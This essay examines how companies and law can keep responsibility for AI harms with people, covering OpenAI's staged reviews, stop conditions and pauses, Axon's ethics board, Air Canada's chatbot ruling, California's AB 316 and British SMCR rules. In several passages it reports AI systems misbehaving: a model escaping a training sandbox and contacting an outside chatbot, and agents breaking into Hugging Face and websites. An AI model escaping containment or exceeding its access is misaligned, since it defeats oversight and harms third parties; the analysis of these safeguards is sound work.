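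Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group had no veto. It recommended safeguards, and leadership could "approve or reject these recommendations".

OpenAI changed its procedures in 2026 after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It now divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public, and requires a review before each move to the next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Managers should find it easier to reject a model at an early review, because they give up much less by holding it back from staff than by missing a date they promised customers. But dividing the review into stages doesn't stop leaders from overruling the reviewers.

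OpenAI also wants its teams to write safety cases, structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), the company says structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, an "aspirational north star".

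A safety case reverses the burden of proof. The testers who doubted the GPT-4o update couldn't show that it was dangerous. Under a safety-case rule, the product team would have had to show that the update wouldn't harm users, and the lack of a sycophancy test would have counted against releasing it. The weakness is that the people who write the case usually want to go ahead, and they can write a long, well-organized argument for doing so.

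David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company after three and a half years. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies take far too little care and that OpenAI moves from one launch to the next too quickly to be cautious, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blamed the culture rather than a missing rule. He also argued that OpenAI's method of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

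The reply doesn't contradict him, because a company can improve its safeguards every month and still launch models too fast for the safeguards to keep up. Robinson is only one former employee, and others may remember the same launches differently. But he was in a good position to know whether the company ever changed a launch date because of a safety report, which is the best test of his complaint. If the company never does, a safety case will become another report that accompanies the launch.

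### When a signature becomes a formality

Companies often answer criticism by promising that a human checks every decision. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes an incident in which human monitoring did not stop a model quickly. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline, and it contacted an outside chatbot while working on a research question. An alert went off within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

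TechSpot doesn't report what the person who acknowledged the alert was thinking, but they may have assumed that the shutdown had worked. If so, the click recorded human involvement even though the person had decided nothing. The Uber operator in Tempe was also a human check who had come to rely on the machine.

Approval can become a formality without anyone behaving badly. People who sign off on hundreds of harmless cases come to expect the next one to be harmless, and they usually have to explain a refusal but not an approval. An engineer may also assume that the approver will catch any serious fault, while the approver assumes that the engineer would not have submitted one. Both are then displacing responsibility, and both can cite a procedure.

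A company can measure how well its human reviewers catch errors. Suppose Ardley hires staff to confirm each match before a guard receives it. Over thirty nights the software would send them about 450 false matches. Ardley could mix in 20 photographs of people it knows are not on the barred list and count how many the staff approve. Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. If the staff approve 18 of the 20, they are missing most of the false matches in the test, and Ardley should stop telling tenants that a person checks every alert.

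Release reviewers are harder to test because they see fewer cases, but a manager could occasionally give them a report with the night figures missing and see whether they ask for the figures. The approval form could also require a written reason for either decision, so that approving takes as much effort as refusing.

### Stop conditions written in advance

People are most likely to find good reasons for a release when the contract is about to lapse. A stop condition lets them decide earlier, before the money is at stake. Ardley could write, "If the cameras wrongly stop more than five people a night in any week, we switch them off until we repair them." A manager who later wanted to keep the cameras on would have to argue for breaking a rule the company had written for this case. That should make moral justification and advantageous comparison harder, though not impossible.

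Conditions on developing AI models are already common in companies' policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before safeguards are ready. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development as well as before release for any model that reached a "Critical" threshold.

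That rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model in development, might meet the Critical threshold for hacking, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned run on hold. This is some evidence that a threshold written sixteen months earlier can affect a company's conduct even when following it is expensive. But OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason, and it might have paused for that alone.

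OpenAI was also rewriting the framework just as the threshold began to matter. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that the company described the original version, mostly written in 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. That may well be true, since nobody in 2023 knew in detail what such systems would do. Still, a stop condition is a much weaker commitment than it seems if the company can rewrite it when it applies. A company could reduce this problem by letting stricter rules take effect at once and making looser ones wait six months.

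The second pause followed the model's escape in September. It covered training, evaluations and running the most capable models with tools. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again. Confidence is a poor condition for restarting, because the people who have to feel confident are the ones who want to restart. TechSpot reports conditions that are easier to check. OpenAI would have to validate its fixes and finish another round of adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards.

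OpenAI also said that it would start a fresh run instead of resuming training of the model that had escaped, so it lost work as well as time. The lost work is better evidence of a real stop than the length of the pause. But both pauses came after something had gone wrong, which is the pattern Robinson criticized. A condition written in advance is more valuable if it stops a run before an incident.

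Someone must also be able to carry out the stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene and is supposed to stop the output even if the system fails. This addresses the broken shutdown, but it doesn't limit how long a person takes to decide. In September, most of the delay came between the acknowledgement and the manual stop, so OpenAI also needs a rule on how soon a person must decide after an alert.

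### An ethics board with no power to stop anything

Outside advisers can resist moral justification because they don't share the company's mission or its sales targets. Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons, had an AI Ethics Board of a dozen academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. The board had some influence in its early years. Members credited it with keeping face recognition out of Axon's products and with persuading the company to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

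The board spent more than a year considering a drone armed with a Taser. The members discussed a narrow use, in which police might send the drone instead of firing a gun. In spring 2022, they voted 8 to 4 against even a pilot study. They knew Axon could go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls it would need.

On 2 June, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced plans to develop Taser drones and station them in schools and other public places, with cameras streaming live video. The Markup (2023) reported that the board had never considered the drone as a response to mass shootings. Axon had promised to consult the board, and members had pleaded with it to wait.

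Nine of the twelve resigned. Only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine had been willing to see the drone tested and can't have resigned simply out of opposition to Taser drones.

Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had argued that the only workable current answer to a mass shooter was "another person with a gun", according to Fortune (2022). His argument has the form of an advantageous comparison because it leaves out responses that involve neither guns nor drones. He may have believed it, and he was right that a Taser is less deadly than a gun. The board could have tested the comparison if Smith had let it.

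On 6 June Axon paused the project. Smith said the announcement was meant to "initiate a conversation on this as a potential solution", according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The board's vote had not stopped the plan, but the resignations and the publicity around them stopped it within four days. Members can use this kind of pressure only once, however, and Axon later bought a maker of military drones.

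Axon's ethics board could have done more if it had been able to publish its advice without the company's permission, and if Axon had been required to answer in writing before any announcement. Axon should also have had to start a new review for each new use it proposed, because approval for replacing a police officer's gun wouldn't cover a drone stationed in a school corridor. An ethics board without such powers can make excuses easier, since managers can tell worried staff that the ethicists are looking into it. Meta's chief ethicist was among those who approved its chatbot rules.

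### Meeting the people who get hurt

The best experimental evidence that people behave differently when the harm is in front of them is old. In Milgram's obedience research, about 65 percent of participants gave the strongest shock when the victim was in another room, 40 percent when he was in the same room, and 30 percent when they had to force his hand onto a metal plate. In Bandura's shock experiment, supervisors punished problem solvers less after hearing them described in humane terms.

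These experiments are stronger evidence than surveys about intentions because they measured what people did. But each participant met the victim only once. Staff who meet tenants every month may grow used to their complaints, as the prison guard grew used to executions. Nobody seems to have tested whether regular contact keeps making these rationalizations harder for people who approve AI systems.

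Axon had also tried a form of regular contact by setting up a Community Advisory Coalition, at the ethics board's insistence, where community leaders could comment on its products. The resigning members praised the coalition but didn't say whether Axon had consulted it about the drones. A company can meet with such a group regularly without consulting it about the most important product.

Ardley's chief executive could spend one night a month at the door of one of the twelve buildings. With fifteen wrongful stops a night across the twelve, she would probably see one. The company should not choose which tenants she meets, and the people who approve releases should also go, instead of sending the communications staff. Ardley should also open a complaints line, because a monthly visit will miss most wrongful stops.

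### Reporting without a name

An employee who sees a danger can decide that speaking up is someone else's job or would achieve nothing. An anonymous reporting channel makes that harder to believe. In the Italian survey, companies with such channels scored lower on organizational moral disengagement, though the association was weak and the channels may not have caused it. Microsoft added a reporting channel after its second review of its work for the Israeli military.

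Anonymity is difficult in small teams. If only four Ardley engineers have seen the night figures, a report that quotes those figures narrows the search to four people. Staff also notice what happens to colleagues. Bot Mutiny cites reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The dismissals may have been justified, and TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson's resignation. But employees who weren't involved can't easily tell whether a colleague was dismissed for leaking or for objecting, so they need to know in advance which kinds of report are safe to make.

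The most common failure of an internal reporting channel is probably that nothing happens after an employee files a report. Reports should go to someone outside the product team who can delay a release, and that person should have to answer each one within a fixed time. If the only answer is "we take this seriously", the channel mainly helps the company respond to journalists.

### Telling programmers what their job is

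Training and codes are the cheapest structures, and one experiment is directly relevant to them. In *'It wasn't me'*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) randomly gave 263 programmers in the United States one of two short texts about what experts think.

In the low-responsibility text, the experts agreed that a programmer's main role is technical and that fairness is a matter for other teams, managers and governments. They also expected autonomous systems to one day have moral agency and bear responsibility themselves. The text therefore displaced responsibility onto both superiors and the algorithm. In the high-responsibility text, the experts agreed that the role is also ethical, that programmers share the duty to prevent bias, and that machines can't be responsible because people design them.

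The programmers then rated nine statements, such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers also measured how much each programmer accepted inequality between social groups, and split the sample at the midpoint.

| Programmers | Average intention after the low-responsibility text | After the high-responsibility text |
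|---|---|---|
| All | 4.72 | 5.36 |
| More accepting of inequality | 3.71 | 5.02 |
| Less accepting of inequality | 5.61 | 5.70 |

The text made a large difference to programmers who were more accepting of inequality and almost none to the others, who already intended to correct bias. If the result holds at work, a statement of responsibility would mostly influence people who wouldn't otherwise have taken responsibility.

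The study measured only what programmers said they would do, minutes after they had read what experts expected of them. It had no group that read neither text, so the high-responsibility text may have raised intentions, or the low-responsibility text may have lowered them. If the low-responsibility text lowered them, companies should first stop telling engineers that ethics belongs to another department. Several of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed already believed something close to what that text said, without an experiment prompting them.

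The AI teams are also a reason for caution, because telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't make the software safer. The programmers only had to agree with statements, whereas the agents had to build software that the researchers tested. People might also sincerely accept responsibility and still not run the test.

General reminders of morality have not worked well. In one experiment, people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but when 19 laboratories repeated it with more than 4,600 people, they found no effect. In the Italian companies, codes of conduct were associated with slightly higher moral disengagement. OpenAI's published principles discouraged flattery, but none of its release tests measured it. A code is probably more useful if it becomes a specific question on the approval form, such as "How many people will this harm in a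 month, and what will happen to them?"

### Comparing the structures

A company that could adopt only one of these structures should probably choose a named owner with the power to refuse, because it has the broadest evidence. A named owner also makes the other structures more useful, since somebody then has to receive the reports, answer the advisers and switch off the cameras. In the table, "moderate" means controlled experiments on people, conducted outside companies, support the mechanism. "Weak" means the evidence consists of single cases, correlations or stated intentions.

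| Structure | Mechanism it should block | Strength of evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner with power to refuse | Diffusion of responsibility | Moderate, with support from the AI-agent teams | An owner without power becomes a scapegoat |
| Release review with a veto | Displacement of responsibility, disregard of consequences | Weak | Leaders overrule it, or approval becomes a formality |
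| Stop conditions written in advance | Moral justification, advantageous comparison | Weak | The company words them vaguely or rewrites them when they apply |
| Anonymous reporting | Diffusion of responsibility, disregard of consequences | Weak | Nobody acts on the reports |
| Ethics board | Moral justification | Weak | The company ignores it or uses it as cover |
| Regular contact with people affected | Dehumanization, disregard of consequences | Moderate for a single meeting, none for regular contact | The company chooses whom to meet, or staff get used to the harm |
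| Training and codes | Displacement of responsibility, including onto the algorithm | Weak | The code is a facade |

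## Can law and outside scrutiny keep responsibility with the deployer?

Managers can drop any of those structures when a contract is about to lapse, but they can't overrule a court. In 2024, for example, Air Canada lost a case over a small refund.

Jake Moffatt booked an Air Canada flight in November 2022 after a grandmother died. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later said that the airline didn't allow this. Moffatt claimed the $880 difference before a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* (2024).

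Business Law Today reports that Air Canada had already admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words", though its representative pointed out that the chatbot had also linked to a page with the correct rule. At the tribunal the airline argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

Many accounts of the case say Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024) quotes the tribunal's reasons, which show that the phrase was the tribunal's own summary of what the airline's position amounted to. According to the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024), an employee who may not have been a lawyer represented the airline, which apparently offered no evidence about who had designed or programmed the chatbot. The case is therefore poor evidence that anyone at Air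 Canada believed the chatbot was to blame. More likely, the airline's representative needed a defence and had no better one.

The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it appears on a page or comes from a chatbot. It also thought customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt won $812.02, according to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*.

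This was an easy case, because the chatbot was giving an Air Canada customer information about Air Canada's fares. Ardley would have much better arguments than the airline did, because it had never dealt with the tenant's brother, whom its cameras misidentified, and another organization wrote the three-alert rule under which the family lost its home.

### Taking one excuse away

California has since barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. In California, the rule would cover both Ardley and the housing authority.

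The ban applies only to that argument, so defendants may still present evidence about causation and about what they could have foreseen. Ardley couldn't tell a Californian jury that the system matched the brother by itself, but it could say that its engineers had never heard of the three-alert rule, or that the authority's lawyers caused the eviction by writing that rule. Either claim might be right. AB 316 thus stops defendants from displacing responsibility onto the algorithm, at least in court, and leaves a judge or jury to weigh any attempt to displace it onto the customer. That distinction seems right, because a customer, unlike a machine, can have a duty.

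AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable, though, so the family would still have to prove that Ardley was careless, using test reports that Ardley holds. In an article for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan proposes easing this burden when a model does something that closely resembles an intentional wrong or a crime. Courts would then let the case reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The break-ins by Claude models during security tests might qualify, but a false match at a door probably wouldn't.

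US Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have proposed going further. On 2 December 2026 they released draft text of the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Anthropic used the word "unintended" for what Claude did on real websites. Under such a rule, that description would be a much weaker legal defence for a company.

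The SAFE AI Act is a long way from becoming law. Only one of its three sponsors is a Republican, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. When the sponsors published their outline in November, Beyer said they were still seeking comments (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A separate proposal from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

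The broadest version is a model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group. It would stop defendants from arguing that a model acted "unexpectedly or contrary to its design". It would also make companies that build the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness.

### Duties before anyone is hurt

A lawsuit begins after the eviction, but the EU's AI Act gives deployers such as the housing authority duties that apply before it. Under Article 26, as adopted in 2024, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it is dangerous. They must also assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee it. Under Article 27,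 public bodies must write down, before they first use the system, whom it will affect, how it might harm them and what they will do if it does.

Face-matching against a barred list would almost certainly count as high-risk. At least two competent people must confirm a match from such a system before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions mainly for police and border authorities.

These duties would have helped the tenant's brother. The authority's lawyers would have had to describe what three alerts could do to a family, and Ardley would have had to supply its accuracy figures with the instructions. Two people comparing the brother's face with the photograph might have noticed that he was someone else. But each might have relied on the other, as people do when they share a decision. An authority in a hurry can also copy its assessment from another city's.

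Nobody can yet test which of these would happen. The high-risk duties were due to begin in summer 2026 (Out-Law, *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*), but EU amendments in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like Ardley's (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

### Protecting the people who speak up

Courts and regulators can act only on what they know, and employees usually know first. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects employees of the companies that build the most advanced models whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents. The company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. Every month, they must tell the person who used it what they have done about the report,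 which makes the report harder to ignore.

The law's weakness is its definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Ardley's engineers wouldn't qualify, because they don't build frontier models and fifteen wrongful stops a night fall below that threshold. Meta's child-safety staff probably wouldn't have qualified either when they objected to romantic chatbots. Californian employees in general may report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, but this helps them little when a harmful product is legal.

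New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A federal discussion draft from June 2026 included whistleblower protections but would have overridden some state AI laws, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026). For now, an American engineer's protection depends heavily on the state, the employer and the size of the harm.

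### Named executives at British banks

British finance offers the best test of whether law can make particular people responsible. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". It concluded that unless responsibility rests with an individual, no one bears it.

Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and was later extended to insurers. Regulators must approve a firm's most senior managers, each of whom has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to fulfill them. The firm must also assign certain tasks, including its approach to outsourcing and whistleblowing, to a named senior manager. Under such rules, one Rite Aid executive would have had to answer for using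 software from a vendor that made no guarantees. Firms must also certify every year that less senior staff in risky roles are fit for those roles.

Most bankers say the regime works. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), about 95 percent of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behavior, and 94 percent of senior managers saw positive changes. Freshfields' *UK Finance report* describes an earlier study by UK Finance, the banks' trade association, in which most participants had also noticed meaningful change.

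Critics told Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, that the regulator's optimism might be premature, and Reid notes that the survey covered fewer than a tenth of about 1,500 institutions. The sample size matters less than the fact that managers were telling their own regulator what they thought of its scheme. The regulator also had no similar group of unregulated firms for comparison.

The evidence about conduct is thinner. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that firms were making only limited use of formal reports of misconduct. It couldn't tell whether the regime had led to larger or more frequent cuts in executives' pay. Lawyers told the reporter Huw Jones that they were surprised by how few penalties there had been. The first case came in 2018, when regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, over an attempt to unmask a whistleblower. The low number of penalties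 could mean that managers now behave well or that regulators struggle to prove misconduct.

The annual certificates have done worse. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that firms said certification produced thousands of individual assessments and the certificate had become a formality. The government plans to remove certification from the statute, which needs new legislation, and to halve the regime's overall burden while keeping senior managers accountable. Most respondents wanted less regulation, and a minority thought certification encouraged accountability below the top. The complaint is still believable, because clear duties for a few people are easier to take seriously than a yearly form for thousands.

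The regime already covers one use of software, as the regulator has issued guidance on senior managers' responsibilities for algorithmic trading. AI companies would be harder to regulate this way, because banks already had supervisors who understood banking and could refuse to approve a manager. Each of the three main US bills on frontier AI would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and that regulator would first have to learn how the industry works.

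### Paperwork, scapegoats and silence

Britain's certificates show how a legal duty can turn into paperwork. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI presents strict liability as the remedy, because a laboratory that pays for any harm it causes has to ask what would make its system safe, rather than which boxes a prosecutor will check. This is a good argument against relying on checklists alone. But strict liability works only if victims can show what caused their harm, and companies that expect lawsuits also produce a lot of paperwork.

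Law can also create scapegoats. Prosecutors charged only the operator after the Tempe crash. In the experiments with the imaginary bank, participants assigned an employee more responsibility when the employee's partner was an AI, and jurors may do the same. Civil courts offer some protection, because an employer generally has to pay for harm its employees carelessly cause at work, but criminal charges and dismissals fall on the individual. If a company can no longer blame the machine, it has more reason to blame the person working with it, so lawmakers need to ask who had the power to refuse.

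The most serious of these problems is probably that liability can keep companies silent about risks. Ramakrishnan argues that fear of lawsuits will discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, and that no adjustment of the liability rules can fully solve this. If Ardley had never measured its night error rate, nobody could cite the figure in court. Anthropic published the details of Claude's false murder tip, though a cautious lawyer would have advised it to publish less. Courts can reduce the problem by treating a failure to test as careless in itself. Lawmakers can also require companies to report incidents, as the SAFE AI Act's sponsors propose, but a company can only report the incidents it has noticed.

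### "It is legal"

Managers can displace responsibility onto the law as easily as onto a customer. "It's legal" is often true, and there is a respectable argument for deferring to the law. Elected legislators, rather than a camera company, should decide what the police may do, and it would be alarming if suppliers overrode every law they disliked. Someone who holds this view consistently is not morally disengaging.

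The statement becomes an excuse when the speaker's own standard is stricter than the law. Ardley's chief executive told her staff that nobody should lose a home over a software error, and she made no exception for lawful evictions. The statement is also a poor defense where legislators haven't yet considered the case. The EU's postponement allows a company to say truthfully that it has no such duty until December 2027, but the cameras will make the same mistakes in the meantime. A useful question is whether the company defers to the law when that is expensive, or only when the law permits a sale.

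Penalties can make harmful conduct easier to excuse. In an experiment that the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, Israeli daycare centers began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and they kept doing so after the centers dropped the fine. Apparently parents had felt some guilt about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine turned lateness into something they could buy. After the judge reduced them, the damages against NSO were less than the company's top price for a year's access to its WhatsApp method. The court also banned NSO from using WhatsApp, which is harder to treat as a business expense.

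Government approval gives managers another excuse. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, and its managers could then say that the regulator had signed off. Approval is still worthwhile because it could stop a dangerous release. But if lawmakers combine it with liability, as the SAFE AI Act's sponsors do with government testing, they should say explicitly that passing the tests is no defense when the model hurts someone.

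### When outsiders find out

Public exposure has often worked faster than legal action. Meta, Microsoft and Axon each reversed a decision soon after reporters or departing advisers drew attention to it, while WhatsApp waited five years for a court to find NSO liable.

But exposure usually changes only the decision it reveals, and it works best on companies that care about their reputation. Publicity alone didn't stop NSO. Reporters also depend on insiders, and companies can respond by making leaks harder, as Palantir may have done by deleting old messages.

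Law and publicity work better together. The sworn testimony about who ran Pegasus exists because WhatsApp sued, and the public knows about the warnings from Meta's child-safety staff because New Mexico sued the company. Each lawsuit forced the company being sued to disclose records it would not have published, well before anyone knew who would win.

Outside auditors could see such records before a release. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be agreeable, which is an argument for the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators. Either kind would need access to the approval files and the customer's plans as well as the model. With that access, an auditor at Ardley could have asked what happens to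 a tenant after three alerts while the chief executive could still change it.
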